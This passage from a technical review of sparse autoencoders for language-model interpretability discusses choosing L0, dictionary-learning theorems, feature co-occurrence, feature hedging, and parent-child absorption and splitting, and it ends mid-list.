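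Setting L0 too high is also easier to undo than setting it too low. The SAE still found the correct atoms when L0 fell from 20 to 11 during training, but many latents stayed wrong when L0 rose from 2 to 11.

### Looking for the right L0 in a language model

Since the true atoms of a language model are unknown, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure how much the learned atoms overlap by averaging |⟨dᵢ, dⱼ⟩| over all pairs. If many latents contain a bit of the same common feature, their directions become more similar and the average rises. In the toy model, the average was lowest at L0 = 11. When they reduced the space to 40 dimensions, so that the 50 atoms could no longer all be perpendicular, the minimum was still roughly at the correct L0.

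Another clue is that the L0 of JumpReLU SAEs in the toy model stayed close to 11 over a wide range of sparsity penalties, though no one had set it to that value.

The right L0 depends on the width of the SAE. With only 25 latents for the 50 features, the best L0 was 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common. This is consistent with the theorem by Peng and colleagues, in which a smaller dictionary needs more atoms per activation, because the theorem requires an exact reconstruction and the narrow SAE leaves out the rarer features. If an SAE has fewer latents than the model has features, its best L0 could therefore be well below k.

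Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, using 500 million tokens for each. The overlap between atoms stayed fairly low as L0 decreased to about 200, then rose sharply below that. They also tested how well a few latents could predict labels in over 100 classification tasks from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), and performance peaked at about the same L0. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the overlap was lowest near an L0 of 200 in BatchTopK SAEs and closer to 250 or 300 in JumpReLU SAEs.

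They compared this with the SAEs listed on both Neuronpedia, a site for browsing SAEs, and SAELens, a training library. They found that most of these have an L0 below 100 and concluded that most SAEs in common use have too low an L0. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* provides some support for this. Among the SAEs available for one layer of Gemma-2-9B, those with higher L0 seemed to do better on the paper's tasks, while width hardly mattered.

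The two tests agree even though the classification tasks use human labels and the overlap measure does not. This is good evidence that an L0 of 10 or 20 harms these SAEs, but weaker evidence that k is about 200. The overlap had a clear minimum in Llama-3.2-1B but was nearly flat over a wide range in layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mostly for ruling out clearly wrong values. At L0 = 750, they also found signs that L0 was too high for some latents and too low for others, so there may not be a single right value.

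The toy model also differs greatly from a language model. It has fewer atoms than dimensions, and 22% of its features are active at once, compared with 0.6% in an SAE with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 200. If the true atoms overlap, as related features in a language model might, the dictionary with the least overlap may not be the correct one. The claim about common SAEs also generalizes from a few layers of two small models to many others.

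### Public SAEs beside the bounds

The table compares some published SAEs with the theorems' limits. The limits are calculated using natural logarithms, with μ and all constants set to 1. The dimension of Gemma-2-2B comes from *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), and its L0 of 200 is the best value from *Sparse but Wrong*. The other L0 values were chosen by the SAEs' trainers or resulted from those choices.

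The last column gives the k log(m/k) requirement without its constant, using L0 for k and the number of latents for m. Garg and colleagues take this requirement from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse coefficients when the atoms are known.

| Model and source of L0 | n | Latents | L0 | √n | √n/log n | L0 · log(latents/L0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan | 768 | 3,072 | 64 | 28 | 4.2 | 248 |
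| Qwen3-1.7B, *Qwen-Scope* | 2,048 | 32,768 | 50 or 100 | 45 | 5.9 | 324 or 579 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, *Qwen-Scope* | 2,048 | 131,072 | 100 | 45 | 5.9 | 718 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 2,304 | 32,768 | about 200 | 48 | 6.2 | 1,020 |
| gemini-embedding-2, Peng and colleagues | 3,072 | 131,072 | 128 | 55 | 6.9 | 887 |
| Qwen3-8B, *Qwen-Scope* | 4,096 | 65,536 | 50 or 100 | 64 | 7.7 | 359 or 649 |
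| Qwen3-8B, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* | 4,096 | 65,536 | 63 to 170 | 64 | 7.7 | 440 to 1,012 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, *Qwen-Scope* | 5,120 | 81,920 | 50 or 100 | 72 | 8.4 | 370 or 671 |

Every L0 in the table is 6 to 32 times √n/log n. Gemma Scope 2, a suite for the Gemma 3 models, includes sparser SAEs. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) gives its target L0 ranges as about 10–20, 30–60 and 60–150. But even 10 active features would exceed √n/log n unless n were above about 8,000, and n is smaller than that for every model in the table.

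The comparison with √n is inconclusive. An L0 of 50 is slightly above √n for Qwen3-1.7B and below it for Qwen3-8B, while an L0 of 100 is above it for both.

The compressed-sensing requirement looks easy to meet by comparison. In every row, n is larger than the last column, by a factor of 2.3 for Gemma-2-2B and up to 14 for Qwen3.5-27B, though the hidden constant could reduce this margin. More importantly, the result assumes the atoms are known and only the coefficients must be found. This makes it plausible that a model could store 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions without losing them, but does not establish whether anyone could learn the atoms from activations.

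It also allows nonlinear decoding, whereas an SAE's encoder is linear apart from its last step. Garg and colleagues prove a stricter lower bound for linear decoding, but it is of little help here because, with 65,536 features and an allowed error of 0.5 per coefficient, it applies only up to k of about 15.

### If the estimate of k is wrong by a factor of three

If the usual L0 of 50 or 100 is within a factor of three of k, then k lies between about 17 and 300. Even 17 is at least about twice √n/log n for the Qwen models in the table, so k would still exceed this limit. A μ above 1 would only lower the limit.

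Whether k exceeds √n does depend on the error. For Qwen3-8B, where √n is 64, k could be far below or far above it. The error matters less for the compressed-sensing requirement. With k = 300, the last column would rise to 1,616 for Qwen3-8B and 1,408 for Qwen3-1.7B, still below n, although a hidden constant of 2 would violate the condition for the smaller model. For Gemma-2-2B, tripling the estimated k of 200 would raise the last column to 2,400, slightly more than n.

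Qwen3-8B is within the limit of √n/log n only if an L0 of 50 overestimates k by a factor of more than six. This seems unlikely given how much variance Delisle and Tan's SAEs left unexplained with 64 latents. It could still be true if much of the unexplained variance is noise, or if the true dictionary is so much larger than these SAEs that it takes many of their latents to approximate one atom. The results on Gemma-2-2B suggest that k is instead higher than the usual L0.

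A k this large is a serious problem for the algorithm that connects samples sharing an atom. With k = 100, n = 4,096, μ = 1 and coefficients of ±1, the unwanted terms in the inner product of two samples would have a standard deviation of up to 1.56, while a shared atom contributes only 1. If the sum of these terms is roughly normal with that standard deviation, the algorithm would connect about three out of four pairs of samples that share no atoms. SAEs don't use this test, so a large k may affect them less. However, alternating minimization, which is closer to SAE training, also failed in experiments with k far above the limit.

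The value of k alone does not rule out the theorems that allow denser supports. An L0 of 100 is 2.4% of n for Qwen3-8B, and an L0 of 200 is 8.7% of n for Gemma-2-2B. The slow method of Barak and colleagues allows k to be a fixed fraction of n, provided features do not occur together too often.

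## Features that occur together

Even the theorems that allow many features to be active at once limit how often the same ones are active together. Many features in language are clearly related. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) introduces its model of activations with a sentence in which a muddy footprint and a broken window together point to a burglary. Such features will not be independent in ordinary text, so the theorems can apply only if they allow enough dependence.

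Spielman and colleagues assume full independence, which means that whether a feature is active does not depend on which others are active, in any combination. Pairwise independence requires this only for two features at a time. Suppose features A and B are each active on half of all tokens, independently of each other, and C is active when exactly one of them is. Any two of these features are independent, but all three are never active together. Arora, Ge and Moitra (2014) make a weaker assumption than either kind of independence. They require only an upper limit on the co-occurrence ratio. This ratio is 1 for independent features.

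### How much correlation does harm

Suppose two perpendicular atoms, a₁ and a₂, are each active on one token in 1,000, always with a coefficient of 1. A simple way to estimate a₁ is to average all the activations that contain it. This average also contains some of a₂, in proportion to how often a₂ accompanies a₁. The table ignores all other features.

| Co-occurrence ratio | Tokens with both, per billion | Share of a₁'s tokens that contain a₂ | Angle between the average and a₁ |
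|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.06° |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1% | 0.6° |
| 100 | 100,000 | 10% | 5.7° |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 100% | 45° |

A ratio of 10 hardly affects the estimate. At a ratio of 1,000, the two features are always active together, so the average is their sum. A single atom along a₁ + a₂ can then replace both, lowering the L1 norm from 2 to √2.

If the two coefficients varied separately, the activations would fill part of a plane instead of a line. But any two different atoms in that plane could reproduce them with two coefficients, so identifying the true pair would still require an assumption beyond sparsity, such as that all coefficients are positive.

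The ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the frequency of the more common feature, so it has to be interpreted alongside the features' frequencies. For two features that are each active on 10% of tokens, a ratio of 10 means that they always occur together.

Small errors from many features can also add up. If a₁ had 100 partners like a₂, each with a ratio of 100 and all perpendicular to each other, their combined contribution to the average would be as long as a₁ (0.1 × √100 = 1). The zero-mean assumption of Arora and colleagues rules this out.

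### Co-occurrence in trained SAEs

In practice, researchers measure how often latents occur together, not how often features do. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom counted how often pairs of latents were active on the same token in SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. They compared this with the product of the latents' separate frequencies, which is the rate expected if the latents are independent. The observed rates were more spread out than the expected rates. Many pairs occurred together much less often than expected and some more often, though the second group was smaller in wider SAEs. Clarke and colleagues conclude that most latents are independent and that a small fraction form clusters.

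A latent outside every cluster could still be correlated with many others, so the clusters do not establish that it is independent. To find the clusters, Clarke and colleagues scored each pair of latents by its Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens where both are active divided by the number where at least one is. They then deleted weak links until no cluster had more than 200 latents. Two latents that are each active on one token in 1,000 and have a co-occurrence ratio of 20 have a Jaccard similarity of only 0.01, the same as two independent latents that are each active on 2% of tokens.

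Co-occurrence is hard to assess for rare latents. The sample for GPT-2 Small had about two million tokens. Two independent latents that are each active on one token in 10,000 would be expected to be active together 0.02 times in this sample. Observing no co-occurrences is therefore uninformative, and a single one gives an observed-to-expected ratio of about 50.

In some of the clusters, the latents' activation strengths (their coefficients) also depend on each other. In one cluster from Gemma-2-2B, a latent for "some of" and a latent for "all of" are both active on phrases such as "most of", and their relative strengths vary with the quantity, from "many of" to "almost all of". This dependence remains even when the support is fixed, which violates a separate condition of the main theorem by Arora and colleagues.

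Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, looked for larger groups. They took an SAE with about 16,000 latents for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, ran 50,000 documents through the model, and counted two latents as co-occurring if both were active somewhere in the same 256-token block. They clustered the latents by the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. One group was active mostly on code and mathematics, and others mostly on dialogue or scientific papers.

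Latents in the same group also tended to have similar decoder directions. The match between groups and directions was 954 standard deviations above chance in one test and 74 in another, so it is real, but it could still be weak. These figures also do not measure the ratio in the theorems, which concerns features active on the same token. Two latents could appear in all the same blocks without ever being active on the same token.

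Groups like these suggest how large the ratios might be. Suppose code makes up 5% of the text, and two features are active only in code, where they occur independently of each other. Their co-occurrence ratio is 1/0.05 = 20. For a topic that makes up 1% of the text, the ratio is 100. Ratios of this size would be a problem for the version of the theorem that doesn't assume zero-mean coefficients. With n = 4,096 and all constants set to 1, a ratio of 20 lowers its limit on k from 8 to 1.8, and a ratio above 64 lowers it below 1.

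### Correlation that the SAE hides or creates

Latents can be less correlated than the underlying features. *PolySAE* (2026) gives the example of the word "Starbucks". An SAE can represent it with a "star" latent and a "coffee" latent, but then it cannot distinguish the company from a text that mentions both. If the SAE instead uses a single "Starbucks" latent and the separate latents stay off, their activations don't show that the two features occurred together. An L1 penalty favors the single latent for the same reason that it favors a single atom along a₁ + a₂.

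An SAE can reverse the sign of a correlation. In a toy model in *Broken Latents*, a specific feature was active only when a more general one was, but the general feature's latent fired only when the specific feature was absent. Judging by the latents, the two features would seem to be negatively correlated.

Both effects make it harder to interpret the finding that wider SAEs have fewer clusters. Clarke and colleagues find it reassuring, because narrower latents might really be more independent. But a wider SAE also has more room for latents that represent combinations of features, and more of its general latents switch off when a specific one fires in their place.

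In other cases the SAE creates dependence. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that latents that are active very often tend to come in pairs with opposite directions, which together reconstruct one direction in the activations. A ReLU latent can't be negative, so the SAE can split a signed coefficient between two latents, one for positive values and one for negative values. A clean split would make the two latents negatively correlated. If each were active on 40% of tokens, they would never be active together, whereas independent latents would both be active on 16% of tokens.

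*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) tested SAEs on concepts with increasingly strong correlations. Each concept was spread over many latents, none of which corresponded to more than one concept. Some of the dependent latents may therefore represent parts of the same concept. In Gemma-2-2B, Clarke and colleagues had to exclude special tokens, such as the beginning-of-text token, because so many latents were active together on them.

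The correlation between features can therefore be higher or lower than the co-occurrence statistics for latents. The topic groups are probably the most reliable result, since they cover thousands of latents and match an obvious property of text.

### Feature hedging

Correlation can also affect the atoms. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features, much as an SAE with too low an L0 does. The simplest experiment used an SAE with a single latent and two perpendicular atoms, a₁ and a₂, in 50 dimensions. Each atom had a coefficient of 1 whenever it was active. Atom a₁ was active 25% of the time, and the frequency of a₂ depended on whether a₁ was active.

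| Relation | Frequency of a₂ with a₁ | Frequency of a₂ without a₁ | Ratio | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | a₁ |
| a₂ only occurs with a₁ | 0.2 | 0 | 4 | a₁ plus some a₂ |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.6 | a₁ plus some a₂, or a₁ alone under a strong L1 penalty |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.57 | a₁ minus some a₂ |

Squared error explains this pattern. Suppose the latent is active exactly when a₁ is. On tokens without a₁, the SAE can only output its decoder bias, and the best bias is the average activation on those tokens, which is a₂ times its frequency there. On tokens with a₁, the SAE outputs the bias plus the latent's atom. The best atom is therefore

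a₁ + (frequency of a₂ with a₁ − frequency of a₂ without a₁) · a₂.

The difference in brackets is 0, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1 in the four rows. In the independent case, the bias learned a₂ with a strength of 0.2. When a₂ occurred only with a₁, the latent's component along a₂ was about a quarter of its component along a₁. This is slightly more than the predicted 0.2, presumably because the encoder had also turned toward a₂.

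A strong L1 penalty prevented mixing only in the positively correlated case. In that case, a latent that contains some a₂ also activates on some tokens where a₂ occurs alone, which increases the penalty. These extra activations don't happen when a₂ never occurs without a₁, or when the latent contains a negative amount of a₂.

With two latents, one for each feature, the SAE learned the true features in both the positively and the negatively correlated case. But Chanin and colleagues think that SAEs for language models almost certainly have fewer latents than there are features, because even very wide SAEs seem to miss some.

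How much a latent picks up from a missing feature depends on both frequency and the ratio. For two features with ratio r, each active on a fraction p of tokens, the difference in the formula is p(r − 1)/(1 − p), which is also their phi coefficient. For p = 0.001 and r = 20 it is 0.019, far less than in the toy model. One rare missing feature would hardly change a latent's direction, though thousands of them might.

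To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on 250 million tokens, added 64 latents, and trained for another 250 million. They also continued training a copy without the new latents. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that later got its own latent, it should lose that part, so its atoms in the two SAEs should differ partly along the new atoms. They measured how much of this difference lay along the new atoms and subtracted the same measurement for 64 random directions.

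For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, this measure was by far the highest in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell as width increased but was still above zero at 65,536 latents, the largest width tested. L0 had a much smaller effect. A single latent added to a separate SAE with 8,192 latents came to respond to CSS files linked from web pages. Of the existing latents, the one that lost the largest component along the new latent's direction responded to "rel", the HTML attribute used for such links.

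This is good evidence that hedging occurs in narrow SAEs. The small effect that remains in wide SAEs is harder to interpret because random directions are a weak baseline. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and both the new atoms and any leftover drift in the old ones may tend to align with those directions even without hedging.

Hedging also interferes with Matryoshka SAEs, which are less prone to switching off general latents. They train nested groups of latents, each of which must reconstruct the activations on its own. The smallest groups are in effect very narrow SAEs, so they hedge more. Chanin and colleagues got better results on several benchmarks by giving each group about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one.

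### Correlation across tokens

The theorems also treat activations as independent samples from a single distribution. Consecutive tokens of a document are not independent, because the topic, the speaker and the language usually stay the same. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, measured this structure in the raw activations of two language models, without using an SAE. They compared the activations with artificial data whose statistics do not change over time, and found three differences:

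- The intrinsic dimension of the activations, an estimate of how many directions they vary in locally, rose steadily with the token's position. In the artificial data it stayed nearly constant.
- The similarity between activations a given distance apart depended on where in the text they were. This is non-stationarity, meaning that the distribution changes over time.
- The activations of the preceding 500 tokens explained up to 80% of the variance of the current one.

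For comparison with the last figure, any 500 linearly independent vectors in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space would explain 22% of a random vector's variance on average. Lubana and colleagues plot a baseline for this reason, and real context explains much more than the baseline does.

Dependence between samples reduces how much information each sample adds, though it does not change which dictionary is correct. If a feature typically stays active for 50 tokens in a row, a million active tokens contain about 20,000 separate occurrences. Dependence also makes the algorithm that connects samples sharing an atom less reliable. Tokens from the same document may share several features, so the algorithm could connect most of them to each other. Three tokens with no atom in common could then share many neighbors, which the algorithm treats as evidence of a common atom.

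Taking one token at a random position from each document would solve this problem, provided the documents are independent. But the 1.8 billion samples that the theorem is estimated to require for m = 65,536 and k = 50 would then have to come from 1.8 billion different documents.

No sampling scheme removes the dependence between features within each activation. If a model's activations keep representing the topic from token to token, features of that topic will be active together on the same token. The rise in intrinsic dimension may also mean that k grows with context, as Lubana and colleagues interpret it. Later tokens would then be the most likely to exceed the theorems' limits. However, intrinsic dimension is not a count of active features. They estimated it across many texts at the same position, so it could also rise because the texts become more different from each other.

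### The L1 penalty as a prior

A trained SAE has assumptions about co-occurrence built into its loss. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a probability distribution that describes what one expects before seeing the data. If the noise is Gaussian, the coefficients that minimize the L1-penalized loss are also the most probable ones under a prior proportional to

exp(−c|z₁|) · exp(−c|z₂|) · …,

where c depends on the noise and on λ, the weight of the penalty. Because the penalty is a sum, the prior is a product, and a product means independence. Two coefficients of 1 cost 2λ whether the features occur together constantly or never. This is stricter than the theorems, which only limit the co-occurrence ratio. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, and its fixed number of active latents even makes them slightly dependent, since one latent can enter only if another drops out.

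The loss is also a sum over tokens, so by the same argument the implied prior makes tokens independent of each other. Lubana and colleagues prove this for SAEs in general, including those that limit the number of active latents instead of penalizing them. The prior also gives the number of active latents the same distribution at every position, which conflicts with their interpretation of the intrinsic dimension.

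Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, apply the argument to images, with patches in place of tokens. They point out that reordering an image's patches would not change the loss. Their modified SAE, which encourages neighboring patches to share part of their coefficients, recovered known concepts better than standard SAEs in 288 of 300 synthetic settings, but the synthetic data had the spatial structure that the modified SAE assumes. The experiments provide no direct evidence about language models, since they use only synthetic data and DINOv2, a vision model.

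Strong enough evidence can override a prior, so an SAE with a prior that treats features as independent can still learn correlated features, as the two-latent SAE of Chanin and colleagues did. The prior matters most when several codes reconstruct an activation about equally well.

Lubana and colleagues trained three kinds of SAE on a billion activations from Gemma-2-2B. For comparison, they also trained a model that splits each code into a part predicted from earlier tokens and a sparse remainder. On web text, this model and the BatchTopK SAE both explained 79% of the variance, but their codes differed. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the SAE codes scored 0.35 to 0.37 against the slowly changing part of the activations and 0.54 against the rapidly changing part. The predicted part of the other model's code scored 0.75 against the slowly changing part and 0.18 against the rapidly changing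 part.

The SAEs also did worse on language whose structure spans several tokens. In 50 synthetic stories, their codes for two tokens from the same event were generally not very similar. In sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is the verb, clustering the SAE codes tended to give the misleading reading, while the predicted codes gave the correct one.

These results suggest that SAE codes underrepresent information that persists across tokens. They are weaker evidence that the atoms are wrong, because the tests compare codes rather than atoms. The comparison also favors the predicted codes, which change slowly by construction because they are weighted averages over earlier tokens.

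## Features that imply other features

Any text that mentions labradors also mentions dogs, and any word that starts with "sh" starts with "s". In such pairs, the specific feature (the child) is active only if the general one (the parent) is. These pairs are common in language, and they violate the theorems' limits on co-occurrence more severely than shared topics do.

The co-occurrence ratio of a strict pair depends only on the parent. Since the child never occurs alone, the probability that both features are active is simply the child's probability, so

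ratio = P(child) / (P(parent) · P(child)) = 1 / P(parent).

A parent that is active on 1% of tokens therefore has a ratio of 100 with each of its children, however rare they are. For n = 4,096 and constants of 1, the weaker theorem of Arora, Ge and Moitra already limits k to 1 at a ratio of 64 (√4096). A parent and child can be active together only if k is at least 2, which the theorem allows only when the ratio is 16 or less, so the parent must be active on at least 6.25% of tokens.

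Their main theorem doesn't cover strict pairs either. It requires the ratio to stay below a constant, but at the feature frequencies it assumes, a strict pair has a ratio of order m/k, which grows with m and is about 1,300 for m = 65,536 and k = 50.

The moment condition of Barak, Kelner and Steurer is less strict. If coefficients have a fixed size, it limits the square root of the ratio of the child's frequency to the parent's. A limit of 0.05 allows a child that is at least 400 times rarer than its parent, such as a single word among all the words that start with "s". It excludes a parent that splits into a few common children.

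### An exchange that leaves the data unchanged

Parent-child pairs also make the dictionary itself ambiguous. Let p and c be the coefficients of the parent and child, and a_p and a_c their atoms. For any number t,

p·a_p + c·a_c = (p + tc)·a_p + c·(a_c − t·a_p).

Let p and c be the coefficients of the parent and child features. Subtracting t times the parent's atom from the child's atom and adding tc to p leaves the activation unchanged. Peng and colleagues use this identity to show what can't be recovered. If t is positive, the new parent coefficient is positive exactly when p is, because c is zero whenever p is zero. The new dictionary therefore reproduces every activation with the same number of active atoms, all with positive coefficients.

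The exchange would not work if the child sometimes occurred without the parent. On such a token p is zero, so the new parent coefficient would be tc, and the new dictionary would use two atoms to represent the child instead of one.

For example, with perpendicular atoms a_p = (1, 0) and a_c = (0, 1), the activation (2, 1) has p = 2 and c = 1. The L1 norms in the table are for a child's atom rescaled to length 1.

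| t | Parent's coefficient | Direction of the child's atom | Angle to the parent's atom | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | (−1, 1) | 135° | 4.41 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | (−0.5, 1) | 117° | 3.62 |
| 0 | 2 | (0, 1) | 90° | 3 |
| −1 | 1 | (1, 1) | 45° | 2.41 |
| −2 | 0 | (2, 1) | 27° | 2.24 |

The value of t can be negative only if the parent's coefficient is nonnegative on every token. Peng and colleagues let the child's coefficient be arbitrarily large compared with the parent's, which rules out negative values of t.

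The data still determine when each feature is active, the parent's atom, and the plane that the two atoms span. The child's direction within that plane and the parent's coefficient while the child is active remain undetermined. Two dictionaries could therefore agree on when every feature is active and still have child atoms at right angles to each other, as with t = 1 and t = −1. These atoms would appear unrelated when compared by cosine similarity.

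### Splitting and absorption

The exchange changes the L1 norm but not the reconstruction. The norm, shown in the last column of the table, falls as t decreases, so an L1 penalty favors moving more of the parent's direction into the child's atom. At t = −2 the parent's coefficient reaches zero, and one latent represents the whole activation.

In feature absorption, a general latent fails to activate where a more specific latent has taken over its direction. In the closely related case of feature splitting, several narrower latents in a larger SAE replace a broad latent from a smaller one. For example, the smaller SAE might have a latent for mathematics, while the larger one has latents for algebra and geometry but none for mathematics in general.

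Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named absorption and produced it in a toy model with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. Each feature had a coefficient of 1 when active. One was active 25% of the time, and the others 5% each. An SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty recovered all four features when they were independent. They then made one of the rarer features active only when the common one was, while keeping its frequency at 5%.

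The parent's latent kept the correct atom but no longer activated when the child was present. The child's latent learned the sum of both atoms. The two remaining features were unaffected. This solution reconstructs the data as well as the correct dictionary does, with a lower L1 norm. With atoms of length 1, the parent and child contribute an average of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 to the L1 norm under the correct dictionary, and 0.20 + 0.05 × √2 ≈ 0.27 under absorption. The encoder can compute the parent latent's activations by taking the inner product of the input with a_p − a_c, which is 1 when the parent is active alone and 0 when the child is active too.

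Absorption occurred in this experiment even though the co-occurrence ratio was only 4 and the SAE had one latent for every feature. So absorption doesn't require a large ratio and, unlike feature hedging, it doesn't require a shortage of latents.

Chanin and colleagues then looked for absorption in language models, using the first letter of a word as the parent. They mainly studied Gemma Scope, a suite of SAEs that Google DeepMind released for Gemma 2 models. One of these SAEs, for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, has a latent that activates on most tokens starting with "s" but not on "short". A second latent activates on "short" and its variants. Its atom has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the direction that a linear classifier uses to detect an initial "s", about a fifth of the value for the first latent's atom. But the second latent activates about five times as strongly as the first, so it contributes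 a similar amount of that direction.

Switching off the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "s" direction from the latent's atom before switching off the latent, the effect was no longer significant. This is good evidence that the latent carries the parent feature and does not merely correlate with it.

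"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in all of the several hundred language-model SAEs tested, and concludes that changing the width or sparsity is not enough to prevent it. In SAEs with a low L0 (few latents active per token), the latents for a given first letter missed many words that start with that letter but rarely activated on other words. In SAEs with a higher L0, they missed fewer words but activated on the wrong ones more often. No SAE identified first letters as well as the linear classifier did.

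### Why an optimal dictionary excludes strict pairs

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, derives absorption and splitting from a condition that any dictionary at a local minimum of the loss must satisfy. The loss is squared error plus an L1 penalty, with non-negative coefficients and atoms of length 1. He makes no assumption about how the data arose, and he lets the coefficients take their best possible values instead of restricting them to what an encoder can compute.

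For two latents, the condition follows from the exchange with a small negative t. Lower the parent's coefficient by s times the child's, where s is a small positive number, and add s times the parent's atom to the child's atom. The reconstruction stays the same, and the parent's average coefficient falls by s times the child's average coefficient. The child's atom becomes longer by about s·cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two atoms. After rescaling it to length 1, the child's average coefficient rises by that proportion. The net saving in the L1 norm is

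s · (1 − cos θ) · (average coefficient of the child).

If the child is sometimes active without the parent, this change would make the parent's coefficient negative on those tokens. To prevent that, one can raise the parent's coefficient by a constant on every token and subtract the same amount through the decoder bias. The constant must be at least s·M, where M is the child's largest coefficient on any token where the parent is inactive. The change therefore lowers the loss unless

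M ≥ (1 − cos θ) · (average coefficient of the child).

For a strict parent-child pair, M is zero, and the right side is positive unless the two atoms are identical. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain a strict pair with two different atoms, for any penalty above zero and any number of latents.

The full condition covers all latents together. It uses scaled coefficients, meaning each latent's coefficients divided by their average. For any latent d, the values of 1 − cos θ between its atom and every other atom must form a weighted average of the other latents' scaled coefficients on tokens where d is inactive. Two features that activate independently easily satisfy the pairwise condition, because each takes its full range of values while the other is inactive.

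Mutually exclusive categories also satisfy the full condition if their atoms are perpendicular and some tokens activate none of them. Splitting and absorption both turn a hierarchy into mutually exclusive categories. Splitting replaces the latent for dogs with one latent per breed. Absorption keeps the latent for dogs but limits it to dogs that have no latent of their own. Dorrell therefore treats absorption as splitting with a leftover category.

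Leaving the child feature out of the dictionary also distorts the parent's latent. If an optimal dictionary has a latent for dogs but none for labradors, a related condition on the reconstruction error implies that the dog latent includes some of the labrador direction, even if the two directions are perpendicular. This agrees with the hedging experiment in which one feature occurred only with another.

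### The test on GPT-2

Dorrell tested the condition on an L1-trained SAE with 24,576 latents for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. He used about 65,000 tokens from OpenWebText, the SAE's training dataset, and compared the 3,700 latents that were active on more than 0.5% of the tokens. None of the 14 million ordered pairs violated the condition. When he lowered the cutoff to 0.2%, he found no violations among 77 million pairs. He also tested 25 latents against sets of up to 100 others and again found no violations.

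To check that violations were possible, he applied the same SAE to data it was not trained for.

| Data | Pairs that violate the condition |
|---|---|
| Layer 8, OpenWebText | 0 |
| Layer 7, OpenWebText | 0 |
| Layer 6, OpenWebText | 22 |
| Layer 4, OpenWebText | 146 |
| Layer 9, OpenWebText | 0 |
| Layer 10, OpenWebText | 3 |
| Layer 8, English Wikipedia | 0 |
| Layer 8, French or German Wikipedia, or code | Some |

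Most of these violations have little to do with meaning. In 18 of the 22 pairs at layer 6, the parent was the same latent. At that layer it was active on every token in the first 40 positions of a passage, compared with 6% to 38% of the tokens at each of those positions at layer 8, so any latent active only early in a passage became its child. On French Wikipedia, a latent for French words in English text was active so widely that it became the parent of a grammatical latent for "as" and "like". The pairs had not been hierarchical in the training data. In one case, the supposed child was active 2,129 times in that data, 2,115 of them without the parent.

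The test is lenient because the average coefficient includes tokens where the child is inactive. A child that is active on 0.5% of tokens with a coefficient of 1 has an average of 0.005. If the two atoms are perpendicular, one token where the child reaches 0.005 without the parent lets the pair pass, as Dorrell acknowledges for single tokens in general. A latent at the cutoff is active about 325 times in his sample, so it could occur with its parent 324 of those times and still pass. Finding no failures on OpenWebText therefore rules out exact containment, but not pairs that are hierarchical with a few exceptions.

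An optimal L1 dictionary would contain no pairs in which one feature strictly implies another, whether or not GPT-2's own features are hierarchical. The absence of such pairs from a trained dictionary is therefore not evidence about GPT-2's features. People who find mostly separate categories among SAE latents could be seeing the effect of the L1 penalty.

### Parents that return in larger SAEs

Peng and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion. They prove that under certain conditions a large enough dictionary has separate latents for the parent and for each child. The conditions are:

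- The atoms come in families of one parent and two children. The same number of families is active in every input, and each active family contributes its parent and exactly one child.
- Each child has at least a fixed probability of being the active one, whichever families are active. No family's presence implies another's.
- The active coefficients lie between 0 and 1, and their joint probability density has fixed upper and lower limits. They can depend on each other, but every combination of strengths must be possible.
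- The learned dictionary may use as many active atoms as the true one, and its squared error is within a constant factor of the best possible for its size. Its atoms must not be close to linearly dependent in groups of up to 2k.

A family is then recoverable if its parent is common enough compared with the families that don't fit into the dictionary. For each of its three features, some latent is active on almost the same inputs as the feature. The theorem promises nothing about the atoms' directions, since the exchange makes the children's directions ambiguous. (The proof does place the parent's learned atom close to the true line, and each parent-child pair close to its true plane.)

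Peng and colleagues attribute feature splitting to the number of latents an SAE has for a family of features, such as the parent "pet" and its children "dog" and "cat". With one latent, the SAE learns mostly the parent, plus a little of each child. With two, it learns one latent for pet-plus-dog and another for pet-plus-cat, so no latent is active for pets in general. With three, it can represent the parent and both children separately. As an SAE grows, the parent's latent should therefore disappear and then return.

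They tested this on gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which produce vectors of 3,072 and 4,096 numbers. They embedded about 90 million texts from 13 datasets and trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. To measure recovery, they used three hierarchies with known labels:

- The first one or two letters of 200,000 common English words.
- The country and continent of about 69,000 cities.
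- The classification of about 123,000 species, from kingdom to genus.

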